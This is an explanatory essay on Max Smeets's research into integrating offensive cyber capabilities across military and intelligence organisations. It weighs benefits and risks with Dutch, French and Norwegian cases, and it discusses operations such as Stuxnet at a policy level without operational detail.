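# Max Smeets on integrating offensive cyber capabilities into military organisations

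## What Smeets means by integration

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies how states use hacking, is an associate fellow at the British defence institute RUSI. His profile page there, *Dr Max Smeets*, lists research posts at ETH Zurich and Stanford University and two books: *No Shortcuts*, on why states struggle to develop a military cyber force, and *Ransom War*, on cyber crime as a threat to national security. Before either book, he wrote two papers on what a state gains and risks when it joins the people who spy through computer networks with the people who attack through them. He presented the first, *Organisational integration of offensive cyber capabilities* (2017), at CyCon, the annual conference on cyber conflict that NATO's cyber defence centre holds in Tallinn. He published a reworked version, *Integrating offensive cyber capabilities* (2018), in the journal *Defence Studies*.

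An offensive cyber capability consists of the people, tools, access and organisation that let a state enter others' computer systems without permission, whether to spy or to cause an effect. In the 2010s many states wanted one for their armed forces and founded cyber commands, military organisations with authority to conduct cyber operations, but most of the skill and access was elsewhere. According to *No Shortcuts* (2023), a Dutch book review in Militaire Spectator, mainly intelligence organisations operated in cyberspace around 2010, with US Cyber Command as the exception. A decade later, Chesney, Smeets and colleagues found in *Policy Roundtable* that more NATO members had or wanted a cyber command than did not. Peru, Brazil and Nigeria were moving the same way. They asked what the new organisations were for if the activity belonged so largely to intelligence agencies. One contributor,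 the political scientist Jon Lindsay, suspected that some of the new American doctrine was "a rebranding exercise" by a young organisation in a crowded bureaucracy.

Even the United States had trouble integrating military cyber operations with intelligence work. *When Routine Isn't Enough* (Smeets, 2017) opens with a complaint from Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, that Cyber Command never produced effective weapons against the Islamic State group. Carter said that when it did have something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use, for fear of losing their own collection. This is one official's account, and Carter adds that he would have understood the objection if the agencies had been producing a steady stream of intelligence. Still, it shows why organisation matters, because two bodies wanted the same networks for different purposes and one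 could slow the other down.

### Spying and attacking through the same door

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets divides state hacking into espionage and effect operations. Espionage operations collect information, usually without anyone noticing. Effect operations are meant to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy, wording also used in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018). They range from flooding a website with traffic to wiping a company's computers to damaging a power station's machinery. When hackers linked to the Iranian government wiped some 20,000 terminals at the oil company Saudi Aramco, they could expect the company to notice, whereas an espionage operation that drew the same attention would have failed. Smeets says that in the West, the law mostly leaves effect operations to the military, while intelligence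 services have run espionage operations through computers since at least the 1980s.

Cyber spying and cyberattack differ much less technically than legally. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 report on American policy, breaks every intrusion into a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. It uses the example of a locked filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is much easier in a Washington office than on the International Space Station. The payload is whatever the intruder does once the drawer is open. Spying and attacking need all three, and only the payload differs. A spy's payload has to run unnoticed and send information back, while an attacker's often doesn't need to stay hidden and sometimes doesn't need to report back. A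 victim who discovers an intrusion may be unable to tell whether it was meant for spying or attack.

One operation can also include both kinds at different stages. Smeets describes a spy who copies files and then wipes parts of the system to cover the traces, which is an effect of sorts. He also describes a military team that first steals information it needs for an attack. The blackout in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 followed the second pattern. The hackers spent months studying the networks and collecting operators' passwords, so most of the operation would have looked like espionage. Then they took down almost 60 substations and left more than 230,000 people without electricity for several hours.

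Secrecy does not reliably separate the two either. Stuxnet, the malware with which the United States and Israel allegedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges at Natanz, was an effect operation, but its makers wanted the damage to look like a series of accidents. According to Smeets, this worked well enough that Iran dismissed some of its own scientists as incompetent. The two therefore differ in purpose and in who has the mandate (the legal and political authority to act), but their operators' daily work overlaps considerably, which makes joining the two organisations tempting.

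### The definition and its limits

Smeets takes his definition of integration from organisation theory and applies it to the state. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, who compared six industrial firms in the 1960s, described integration as the process of achieving unity of effort among an organisation's parts. Smeets acknowledges that dozens of other definitions exist, but this one suits him because it concerns links across functions and treats integration as a process, which means that it comes in degrees. A government can integrate its spies and its soldiers without merging them, and two agencies with separate budgets may be better integrated than two halves of one ministry whose staff never talk. Lawrence and Lorsch also expected a research department and a sales department to think differently, and saw integration as getting them to work together despite their differences.

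"Integration" could still cover almost anything a government does about cyber security, so the 2017 paper includes a table of six types, one defensive and one offensive at each of three levels. Smeets studies the offensive type at the lowest level, where the parties are government bodies that already do cyber work. (An example of the defensive type at this level is the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which the United States set up in 2015 to pool what its agencies know about foreign hackers.) He says he chose this level because it had received the least rigorous analysis and the stakes were potentially the highest. States say hardly anything about how they build offensive capabilities, though they discuss their defensive partnerships fairly freely.

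The choice excludes companies that sell software flaws or hacking tools to governments, proxies (hackers who work for a state without belonging to it), and allied states. Excluding allies is awkward because Stuxnet, the most famous effect operation, was by most accounts a joint project of two countries, so whatever unity of effort it needed had to extend across a border. A state could be well integrated in Smeets's sense and still depend on a contractor or an ally for the most important part of an operation.

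He also leaves aside how cyber operations are combined with conventional forces, which he calls "force integration" and discusses in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*. His example there is the Israeli air raid on a Syrian nuclear site in September 2007. Israel allegedly fed Syria's air defences a false picture of the sky so that F-15s and F-16s without stealth technology could reach the target unnoticed. The raid required a cyber unit and an air force to act in the right order, and if the cyber operation had failed, the air strike might have ended in disaster. The integration papers concern an earlier stage, when a state is still working out how its spies and cyber soldiers should build the capability.

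### What a good capability looks like

Integration is worthwhile only if it produces better capabilities. Smeets judges a capability by whether it is effective, lawful, cost-efficient and permanently available.

The last of these, permanent availability, is the least obvious to anyone used to conventional weapons, because a state has to keep working to maintain it. A stored shell will still work next year, but a cyber capability depends on the target staying the same, and the target's owner may install an update tomorrow. Smeets thinks the common description of cyber weapons as "single-use" goes too far, because patches take time to spread and only a minority of these weapons rely on a zero-day, a flaw that is not yet publicly known. He accepts that the odds of getting in fall after the first use. Access can also depend on where the target is. The National Academies chapter gives the example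 of a submarine whose office network may connect to the internet in port but cannot do so under water.

This puts the criteria in conflict. Lawfulness costs money because a state must test its tools and write off those it rejects. The Morris worm, which crippled much of the early internet in 1988, supposedly because of an error in how it spread, shows why testing matters. Availability also costs money because, as Smeets points out, a state that wants to respond to an opponent's military moves wherever they occur needs a capability for each likely theatre and must keep each one up to date. An arrangement that does better on one criterion may well do worse on another, so the case for integration has to consider all four together.

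Firms integrate partly to make their products uniform, but Smeets does not include uniformity as a fifth criterion. He does not want it for cyber operations because they depend on deception. He cites Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, who observed that there is no "forced entry" in cyberspace, since an intruder gets in by making a system do something its designers believed they had ruled out. Once a trick has worked, defenders know what to look for. Stuxnet hid its harmful code and played the control room at Natanz a 21-second loop of old readings so that everything seemed normal. Anyone who tried this again there would face engineers who now suspect sabotage whenever a centrifuge breaks. Uniform habits also reveal who is behind an operation. In 2012 the security company FireEye examined four attacks that used different exploits, lures and first-stage malware. It concluded that one team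 was behind them because all four had come from the same server.

The argument rests more on the logic of deception than on a count of operations, and it can be overstated. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, attacked Ukraine's power grid repeatedly, and Smeets himself says in the podcast that it improved as it learned how the grid worked. He also thinks the attack on Saudi Aramco may have served Iran's purposes, even though the malware contained several coding errors.

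Smeets accepts limits on operators' freedom. A military command must obey the laws of armed conflict, which restricts how much it can reward risk-taking, and one operator's use of a zero-day may spoil another's plans. He suggests routines that leave room for individual judgement, and more varied recruits than government personnel offices usually produce. Integration, in roughly Lawrence and Lorsch's sense of unity of effort, then requires somebody to know which flaw each team is using and when, while the teams keep varying their methods.

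### Forms, and why he recommends none of them

Integration can take several forms. One person can direct both the intelligence agency and the cyber command, as in the American dual-hat arrangement. Intelligence staff can work inside the command. The two organisations can also train their people together or let staff move back and forth between them. A government may use one or several of these forms, which address different problems. A shared director can settle a dispute over whether to attack a network or keep listening to it, but having one does not in itself teach soldiers how to get into a network. The quarrel Carter described took place while a single officer led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, the main American agency for electronic spying, so a shared director evidently does not produce unity of effort on its own.

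Smeets names no ideal configuration. A blueprint drawn up in 2017 would have suited few of the states he has in mind, because their starting points differ so much. Germany gave its new command a broad remit over "cyber and information space", while the Dutch command has a narrower one. Denmark was spending about $10 million a year on attack and defence together, too little for much of what the United States does. Organisations are also shaped by their history, and most governments were reorganising theirs while still writing the strategies those organisations were supposed to serve.

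The caution is sensible, but it means that Smeets can tell a government what to watch for without telling it which of the four forms of integration to try first. His claims concern what more integration tends to bring, whatever its form, and there is no strong reason to expect a joint training course and a shared director to have the same effects.

### From the conference paper to the journal article

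Both versions put forward three benefits and three risks and judge that the benefits outweigh the risks, but the emphasis changed. The abstract of the 2017 paper starts with governments that keep changing and creating organisations to deal with the cyber threat, then turns to the possible effects of integrating offensive capabilities. Military and intelligence bodies are included but are not the main subject. The abstract of *Integrating offensive cyber capabilities* focuses on them, describing "whether (and how) to integrate their intelligence and military capabilities" as one of the key dilemmas for states founding a cyber command.

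The third benefit changed with it. In 2017 Smeets called it improved resource allocation, which any organisation might hope to gain from restructuring. In 2018 he called it reduced mission overlap, which presupposes two organisations with missions similar enough that they risk duplicating work. The new wording is easier to check against real cases, because one can look for the duplicated work. It also ties the argument more closely to states that already assign spying and attacking to separate bodies.

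## Three benefits, three risks and how they are connected

Smeets's case for integration rests on the overlap between spying and attacking. When both need the same access and much of the same skill, a state that separates its spies from its cyber soldiers will pay for some things twice and be slow to hand over others. But two of his three risks come from the same overlap, so a state can't get all the benefits without those risks.

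### What a state gains

Smeets expects integration to make interaction smoother because an effect operation uses the results of earlier intelligence work, as the Ukrainian blackout did. When separate organisations do the two jobs, each handover can cause delay, misunderstanding or refusal. The state should have a working capability sooner and with fewer mistakes if the same people do both jobs or two teams work side by side.

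His evidence in the 2017 paper is Stuxnet, which he discusses there only in general terms, but he gave more detail in his interview with Hear This Idea. The United States and Israel first mapped the centrifuge plant at Natanz, then replicated its set-up with centrifuges from the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi and tested their code on it repeatedly. This took nuclear scientists as well as hackers. The example supports his premise, since writing that code required a great deal of intelligence about one particular plant.

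Stuxnet gives much less support to Smeets's conclusion, because it shows close cooperation between separate bodies, allegedly in two countries. The journalist David Sanger, whom Smeets quotes, traces the idea to US Strategic Command, the headquarters that oversees the American nuclear arsenal. Two security researchers, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler, concluded in a report covered by SC Media that Stuxnet came out of a modular framework for collaboration among "diverse, independent threat actors". They linked four teams to its different phases, starting perhaps as early as 2006, before US Cyber Command existed. Smeets can answer that by integration he means only unity of effort. In that case Stuxnet supports even the loosest form of integration, and a government can't cite it as a reason to merge anything. Stuxnet is also a single success, and showing that separation does harm would require examples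 of operations that failed because of it.

His argument about knowledge is stronger. Some of what operators know is explicit, such as a map of a network or the documentation for a tool, and one organisation can send it to another in a file. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down. In the interview, Smeets says many of the best hackers learned partly by playing around as children, which is hard to turn into a curriculum. Some armed forces believed a six-week course was enough, while others have come to think operators need at least a year. Operators also lose their skills if they don't use them.

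Military operators often get little chance to use their skills. Smeets points out that a cyber command in Germany or the Netherlands needs a parliamentary mandate to operate, so in peacetime its people train on cyber ranges, which are artificial copies of real networks. Many European ranges cost a few million, whereas the US Army has been investing about a billion in one. Even a good range is a poor substitute for a real network with people defending it. Spies break into such networks all year round, and soldiers who work with them can learn by doing the same. The work also gives these soldiers a reason to stay, since they would otherwise spend years preparing for operations that never happen.

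The benefit depends on people working together, however, so secondments may deliver most of it. Smeets also hopes for more diverse knowledge, not just better knowledge, but soldiers who all learn from one agency may pick up its habits, and Smeets himself has explained why uniform habits are bad for deception.

The remaining benefit is less duplication. Two organisations that break into networks will recruit the same scarce people, write similar software, rent servers to hide behind and look for ways into the same targets. Pooling these efforts saves money, which may decide whether a small state can afford a capability at all. Some duplication is useful, though, because when the two organisations use separate tools, a defender who discovers one set learns little about the other.

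### Shared methods blur intent

Smeets takes his most serious risk from Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber security whose book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* adapts an old idea from international relations, that the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe. Buchanan argues that a state that wants even the option of a targeted cyberattack must enter the other side's network long beforehand, look around and adapt its code to what it finds. If the other side discovers the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intrusion is a contingency plan or the start of an attack.

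States also break into networks to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers, got into five of the computers they worked from. It found their new tools and information about their future targets. The intrusion was defensive, but there is no reason to think it would have looked that way to Beijing. Buchanan adds that the attackers who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intruder would.

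Smeets argues that integration makes it even harder for a victim to judge an intruder's purpose. Victims judge this partly by who the intruder is and which tools it uses. If a spy agency that never attacks has its own malware, a victim that finds this malware has reason to think it is only being spied on. Once the same people use the same tools for both purposes, the victim loses this clue and may assume that an attack is coming. Governments often promise a proportionate response to a cyberattack, and Spain's national strategy includes the phrase. But theft and sabotage call for different responses, and a government that finds an intruder who has not yet done either has to guess which one is intended.

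Such guesses have been wrong before. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a discussion of his book, Buchanan recalls a 1998 intrusion into American military networks that officials named Solar Sunrise. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old doing it for fun.

Solar Sunrise shows that misreading is possible, but not that integration makes it more likely, which is a weak spot in Smeets's argument. Spying and preparing an attack look alike whoever does them. Integration only removes whatever the victim could have learned from the organisational divide, and a victim who can't tell Iraq from four young hobbyists was not learning much from it. Targets are often a better clue. According to Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, the intruders in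 the recent "Typhoon" campaigns have placed themselves inside the civilian infrastructure on which American forces depend, so that they can delay a deployment in a crisis. That judgement about their aims would stand whether or not their employer also ran a spy service. Integration probably does intensify the dilemma, but only modestly.

### Would fear really spiral?

Smeets repeats the argument in *No Shortcuts*. Jake Sepich, a graduate student who wrote American University's review of the book, doubts that the dilemma works in cyberspace as it does with conventional arms. Bombs and guns can be used against any enemy, so a neighbour's new stock of them threatens everybody within reach. A cyber tool has to fit its target, so a state that feels threatened may be unable to build one that works against the state it fears, in which case the spiral stalls.

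Buchanan's account contains the best reply to Sepich's objection. Because a cyber tool has to fit its target, the attacker must enter the target's network early, and a victim who finds the intrusion will fear it. An artillery shell can sit in a depot at home without alarming anyone across the border. Some cyber attacks also need little fitting. Sepich himself describes states that face few legal constraints and strike wherever their existing tools work. Still, his objection narrows the danger. When other states learn that a government has brought its spies and cyber soldiers together, they have little cause for alarm until they find its people in their networks.

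Sepich also objects that Smeets does not distinguish small states from large ones. By the book's count, only seven countries (Britain, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) have carried out effect operations. He thinks the large powers need not worry if any other state integrates its forces. According to *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, Buchanan considered a similar objection, that capabilities are so uneven that one more intrusion hardly changes a state's fears. He answered that states of more equal strength still face the problem. So a small state's cyber command may not worry the United States but may still worry a rival of its own size. But Sepich is right about the large powers, and this helps Smeets's overall case, because many of the states now deciding how to set up a command are small or medium-sized.

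Jon Lindsay raised a more general doubt in the same roundtable. He wrote that states that suffered disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. He also cited war games by Jacquelyn Schneider in which American officials and officers avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. Buchanan agreed that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a physical strike and called the evidence mixed, but he worried that leaders might be less restrained in a crisis that was already under way. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which he later co-wrote, examines that situation between the United States and China and acknowledges that other scholars have found little empirical evidence for the escalation he fears. The risk Smeets describes is therefore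 plausible, but so far it is supported more by reasoning than by actual cases.

### Shared tools fail together

The risk to the budget follows from how quickly cyber capabilities lose their effectiveness. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argued that how long a capability lasts depends on the vulnerability, the access and the payload, and on who is attacking and who is defending. He thinks this may help explain why states use cyberweapons less than espionage tools.

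Integration can further shorten the time these tools remain useful. Once a defender has found a piece of malware or a server, it can look for the same thing elsewhere, which puts every other operation that relies on it at risk. Effect operations are the most likely to expose the tools because victims usually notice them. Sharing tools can therefore save money at first but add to costs later.

An example with invented numbers, which is not Smeets's, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a state runs one effect operation with an 80% risk of exposure each year and four espionage operations with a 10% risk each, and that these risks are independent. If the operations use separate tools, an exposure ends only one of them, so the state loses an average of 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 operations a year. If all five share one toolset and any exposure ends them all, the chance of a year without exposure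 is 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases the state loses all five, so it loses an average of 4.3 operations a year.

| Arrangement | Toolsets to build at the start | Operations lost per year (average) | Toolsets to replace per year (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate toolsets | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One for the effect operation, one for the four espionage operations | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
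| One toolset for everything | 1 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Sharing everything saves four toolsets at the start and a little on replacements, but the state loses about three more operations a year, along with the access and information each one provided. If every toolset costs the same and the state replaces whatever it loses, sharing is cheaper in the first year unless an operation is worth more than about 1.4 toolsets. From the second year, only the small saving on replacements remains, so sharing is more expensive if an operation is worth more than about a tenth of a toolset. This matches Smeets's prediction that the costs appear in the long run.

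In the middle row, the effect operation has its own tools. This preserves three quarters of the initial saving and adds less than a third of the extra losses, because most of the damage comes from tying quiet operations to a noisy one. Armed forces may have other reasons to want their own tools. US Cyber Command has proposed developing "loud" cyber weapons for occasions when it wants the victim to know who attacked, and spies would not want to share those. According to Smeets, Russian hackers at first relied on simple, almost disposable data-wiping programs in Ukraine.

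Real exposures are seldom as total as the illustration assumes. In 2011, when Stuxnet was already public, the Hungarian researcher Boldizsár Bencsáth was studying an unfamiliar piece of malware, later known as Duqu. According to The Intercept (2014), he reread the technical literature on Stuxnet and found that the two had nearly identical encryption routines and shared a decryption key. The shared code showed him what Duqu was related to, but he already had Duqu before he noticed the link. *The Cousins of Stuxnet* (Bencsáth, Pék and colleagues, 2012) added two more relatives, Flame and Gauss. Gauss monitored transactions at particular banks, while Stuxnet was built to break centrifuges, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky connected all four programs through shared modules, as SecurityWeek's *Defending Against Complex Cyber Attacks Requires a Radical Approach to Security* describes.

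Flame also shows that a toolset can be rebuilt after it is exposed. It seemed to vanish after its discovery in May 2012, but SC Media reports that a new version appeared about two years later, so its operators evidently had the means to rebuild it. Smeets argues that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers, and the same is probably true of shared toolsets. A small command has the most to gain from sharing but would find it hardest to recover from losing its tools.

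Lindsay draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. If spying and attacking depend on the same methods, a failed attack can end the spying too, so a state with good intelligence access has a reason not to attack. The risk to the tools then reduces the risk of escalation, and adding the two risks as if they were independent would overstate the danger. The drawback is that Carter, the former defence secretary, complained about exactly this restraint.

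### Cyber mission creep

"Mission creep" usually refers to a military campaign whose aims keep growing. Smeets uses "cyber mission creep" for an organisation that uses offensive cyber capabilities beyond its core mission, though he does not claim that the causes are the same. His premise is that integration gives an organisation access and tools that can do more than its mandate covers, and he fears that it will eventually use them beyond that mandate. In the intelligence form, a service that exists to collect information starts to cause effects, while in the military form, a command that exists for armed conflict starts to use its capabilities outside armed conflict. In both cases, operations may go further than the government intended in its foreign policy.

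It can be hard to say when mission creep has happened. The NSA documents that Buchanan discusses describe a system that can respond to an incoming intrusion by resetting connections or sending malicious code back. That would clearly be mission creep for an agency that only collected intelligence, but the NSA also defends American networks. Mission creep is just as hard to identify in the military. Letting soldiers join the spies' operations in peacetime would give them the practice they lack, but a parliament that has limited its cyber command to wartime might regard this as the first step beyond the command's mandate.

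Integration may not be the main cause either. Rebecca Slayton, another contributor to the roundtable, observes that officials who say cyberspace favours the attacker are often asking for more authority and money for offensive operations, and that Cyber Command's rapid growth suggests they have had some success. An organisation that seeks more authority and money can expand beyond its mission without integrating with another. This proposition has the least developed mechanism of the six, but governments can do more about it than about the others because they write the mandates and can enforce them.

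### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Smeets judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but this does not follow from his six propositions, because he does not estimate the size of any benefit or risk. The sizes would also be hard to compare. Faster handovers and lower costs are everyday gains for the state that integrates, while escalation is rare and would also hurt other states, which had no say in the decision. Smeets himself warns that a government that ignores the risks may set off cycles of provocation with disastrous consequences. Even a small chance of that could outweigh years of savings, or the chance could be too small to matter, and his argument does not establish which.

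The answer also depends on the form of integration, because tacit knowledge passes between people while joint exposure comes from shared code and servers. A state that lends its soldiers to the intelligence service but gives them separate tools for attacks could get much of the learning with only a modest security risk. A state that merges its toolsets but keeps its people in separate buildings would get little of the learning and take on a large security risk. A single verdict on integration averages over these cases, so it will fit few governments well.

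Smeets calls the work theoretical and asks for comparative studies to test it. Such a study would have to compare states that integrated to different degrees, looking at how long they took to build a capability, how many operations they lost after an exposure and how often they exceeded their mandates. Governments keep nearly all of this secret. Even if they published it, there would be few cases to compare, because only seven countries are known to have carried out effect operations.

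## Who should command: separate, cooperating or centralised organisations

Laws, budgets and parliamentary papers show much about who commands a government's cyber operations, even though the operations themselves are secret. A government must decide who holds access to foreign networks, who may act in peacetime and who gives orders in war. It can give these powers to one organisation or divide them. If an intelligence agency holds the access and the military gives the orders, the military depends on what the agency chose to do in the years before the war.

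Researchers have paid little attention to these decisions. In a 2023 paper for Chatham House, a British think tank, Juliet Skingsley called the way states authorise offensive operations an "under-studied indicator" of how they see the risks. Takashi Seto's 2024 Japanese study of the American and Dutch cyber forces, *民主主義国家の「サイバー軍」による攻勢的サイバー作戦能力の整備と運用*, found hardly any research tracing how governments bring military operators and intelligence agencies together. Seto names one recent exception, Tobias Liebetrau's 2022 comparison of the Netherlands, France and Norway.

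### Dutch, French and Norwegian answers

Liebetrau worked from official documents, press reports, academic literature and interviews with military personnel, civil servants and scholars. He chose the three countries partly for language and access to interviewees, and he calls his conclusions tentative. He labels the Dutch model collaboration, the French one separation and the Norwegian one centralisation. In 2022 the three governments had divided the powers roughly like this:

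| Country | Who holds most of the access | Who may act in peacetime | Who runs cyberattacks in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Intelligence services | Intelligence services | Defence Cyber Command |
| France | Foreign intelligence service (DGSE) | Mainly the DGSE; the military's role is unclear | Military cyber command (COMCYBER), perhaps with the DGSE |
| Norway | Intelligence Service | Intelligence Service | Intelligence Service, together with the armed forces' operational headquarters |

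The French label is a little misleading, because the separation France insists on is between attack and defence. A civilian agency, ANSSI, protects government networks and has no part in the offensive missions of the military and the intelligence services. COMCYBER, created in 2017 under the chief of staff of the armed forces, runs military cyber operations. The DGSE was hacking long before that, and the boundary between its work and COMCYBER's is much less clear. A French government review in 2018 accepted that the intelligence services might also use offensive capabilities, but did not explain when or with whom. According to the scholar Stéphane Taillat, a significant part of French offensive operations belongs to the DGSE and falls outside the military's published strategy. He thinks the ambiguity is partly deliberate.

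Even the separation between attack and defence has weakened. ANSSI may neutralise an attack on France by entering the computers it comes from, which could count as an offensive operation. Its head, Guillaume Poupard, said in 2020 that by 2025 France would need common platforms for defenders and attackers. So France isn't a clear example of what happens when a state keeps its spies and cyber soldiers apart.

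Norway, a clearer case, has no separate cyber command. Its foreign intelligence service, which serves both military and civilian purposes, plans and carries out every offensive cyber operation. In 2018 the defence ministry rejected a command outside the service as "an unfortunate and costly solution". It expected such a command to duplicate capabilities and blur the difference between offensive operations inside and outside military campaigns. That same year, Smeets described the benefit of avoiding these problems in almost the same words, calling it reduced mission overlap. The ministry later told Liebetrau that attacking a target requires understanding it very well, which takes intercepted communications and other intelligence. That supports Smeets's argument about smoother interaction, though the ministry was defending its own arrangement.

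Liebetrau warns that Norway may only have moved the friction inside a single service. Somebody there still has to decide whether disabling an enemy system is worth losing a source of information. A single chief can decide faster than two rival agencies, but outsiders are less likely to hear about any dispute. The public knows about the American quarrel over the Islamic State group because Carter, a former defence secretary, complained about it. If those who wanted to attack had worked for those collecting intelligence, the quarrel might not have become public.

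Despite their differences, all three countries assume that military cyber power depends on the skills, information and infrastructure of the intelligence services. Liebetrau doubts that their governments have systematically worked out what this means for how they organise, and he expects none of the models to produce an effective capability by itself.

### A Dutch command that has to wait for war

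Smeets published a study of the Dutch Defence Cyber Command in 2023. He used parliamentary debates, government publications, academic work, press reports and anonymous interviews with people from the intelligence services, the armed forces, companies and research institutes, as well as interviews by other researchers and journalists. Because the study is exploratory and covers one country, it is better evidence of how a problem arises than of how common it is.

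The Dutch government built its cyber command during deep defence cuts. In 2011 the defence minister announced savings of €635 million but still made room for cyber operations, which were a cheap way for a shrinking military to look modern. The command started work in June 2015 as part of the army, and since July 2018 it has answered directly to the Chief of Defence. Its yearly budget stayed under €25 million, which Smeets thinks could pay for smaller effect operations but probably not for a full range of complex ones. Dutch officers lowered their expectations as well. Paul Ducheine, a brigadier-general, said that sometimes "a bow and arrow can be enough", and pointed out that flooding a website with traffic can also shut it down.

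Restrictions on its peacetime work were a bigger problem for the command than money. The government wanted it to support other forces during armed conflict, and later also to deter attacks. To do either, its operators need to know the target's networks and have a way in before the fighting starts. Dutch rules bar them from collecting information in peacetime, and even from the reconnaissance that would tell them which targets to prepare for. The military scholar Peter Pijpers asked how the command can do its wartime job "if it is not allowed to do anything in peacetime".

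The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, has the authority to break into networks and answers to the defence ministry's top civil servant. Since 2014 it has run a joint cyber unit with its civilian counterpart, the AIVD, and in that year the unit got into the networks of a Russian hacking group. So the Netherlands had capable hackers, but the Chief of Defence couldn't give them orders.

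Handing over their access is difficult. Two MIVD employees, writing anonymously, explained that login details and knowledge of the servers that control the malware are often useful only to someone who also knows the target and its surroundings well. Much of this knowledge of the target is tacit. A cyber soldier who receives the password on the first day of a war may not know which machine matters, what normal traffic looks like or which action will alert the defenders.

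The ban on peacetime work also makes it harder to find and keep good people. Cyber commands often tell recruits they will do things that would be illegal in a private company. The Dutch command could hardly offer that, and its operators had no real operations in which to improve their skills. Smeets cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's observation that most government bodies perform their function every day, while armies spend most of their time preparing for theirs. Soldiers can at least drive the tank they would use in a war, but the Dutch operators couldn't look at the network they might have to attack.

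### Exercises, reservists and joint teams

The Dutch government tried three remedies, including having a company build a cyber range for the command in 2016 and sending teams to Locked Shields, a large international exercise in which the Netherlands first took part in 2013. Locked Shields had the usual limits of practising on an artificial network, and the Dutch teams were defending theirs, which had about 35 virtual machines, rather than attacking one. The exercise was useful training, but it didn't teach them how to remain undetected in a foreign ministry's network for a year.

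The command also recruited reservists, civilian specialists whom it could call up when needed. It had appointed 13 by 2016 and 30 by November 2018, against a target of 150. After the ministry relaxed some physical and medical requirements and held regular recruitment days, the number reached 72 in October 2019, with another 48 selected and awaiting appointment. Even if all of them joined, the command would be a fifth short of its target. More reservists would not have solved the underlying problem, because someone who arrives in a crisis does not know the target of the operation. Security clearances also take time and money.

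The most promising remedy is the joint cyber mission team, which the government announced in its 2018 cyber strategy. These teams combine personnel from the MIVD and the armed forces. In peacetime they work under the intelligence law, so soldiers can take part in real intrusions. When the government deploys the armed forces, the team moves under the Chief of Defence and can use what it has learned. Because the same people work under both mandates, they avoid most of the handover.

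Smeets considers these teams the most promising of the three, but the ministry did not try them during the Dutch missions in Mali or Iraq. Sergei Boeke, another scholar of Dutch cyber policy, expects that with these teams the command would be a sort of miniature staffing agency with capacity only for small interventions, while most of the expertise would remain in the joint intelligence unit. The teams also bring back the risk that a victim mistakes spying for the start of an attack.

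The Dutch experience supports two of Smeets's three benefits. Separate organisations found it hard to pass on access, and operators who could not work alongside spies struggled to gain the necessary knowledge. The small budget makes it plausible that duplication would be expensive, but Smeets did not measure how much either organisation spent on duplicated work. The case provides almost no evidence about his three risks. Liebetrau found no public sign in 2022 that the command had ever carried out an offensive operation, so there was no known exposure of shared tools or alarmed victim to study. The command is also allowed to do so little in peacetime that it is a poor test of mission creep.

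The Dutch case shows that a separate command with a wartime mandate is a bad combination, but not how much of the trouble came from the separation and how much from the mandate. A government could change either one. The Dutch parliament could let the command explore foreign networks without bringing it closer to the MIVD. The command would then gain practice and its own access, though with some duplication. Norway avoids the problem because its attackers belong to a service that may already spy in peacetime.

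### Why have a separate command at all?

Norway's solution looks like the obvious one for a small state if its intelligence services have the people and the access. Seto asks why some democracies nevertheless create a separate military force. One reason is that using a cyberattack in a military campaign takes a lot of coordination with other services, ministries and allies. Seto assumes that intelligence agencies are badly suited to this work because they are supposed to stay neutral towards the policies they inform. Another reason is that these agencies are reluctant to risk their sources in an attack. A separate force that includes former intelligence staff can press for attacks and still know how to work with the agencies.

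On this view, a new command can be a means of integration even though it adds another organisation. Seto concludes that the American and Dutch forces served these purposes, within limits set by national strategy, domestic politics and law. The argument is weakest for a country like Norway, whose intelligence service already belongs to the defence sector and works with the operational headquarters.

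The best arrangement also depends on the kind of attack. Daniel Moore, a former cyber operator in the Israeli military, distinguishes "presence-based" operations, in which attackers must first get into a network and stay there unnoticed, from "event-based" ones, in which they attack a target directly and see the effect almost at once. Sabotaging a power station is usually presence-based and may take months or years to prepare. An event-based operation, such as jamming an enemy unit's communications from a nearby vehicle, needs much less help from a spy agency, but a commander at the front must be able to use it without waiting for permission from the capital.

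Smeets's argument for integration fits presence-based operations much better than event-based ones. The Dutch army, too, seems to have moved away from integration. In 2021 it set up a company for cyber and electromagnetic activities, separate from the Defence Cyber Command, and Seto sees signs in the limited public information that the company is meant for event-based attacks. A state could sensibly keep long intrusions closely tied to its intelligence services and give battlefield tools to the army.

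### When allies organise differently

In a paper for the 2019 CyCon conference, Smeets compared the military cyber organisations of NATO members and presented a framework for analysing their path towards offensive operations. According to the proceedings, CCDCOE's *11th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2019), the paper analysed these organisations empirically and proposed solutions to the organisational problems they share. He cites it in *NATO allies' offensive cyber policy*, a later essay for the Dutch think tank HCSS, where he writes that since 2018 most allies have founded a military command or unit with a mandate for effect operations.

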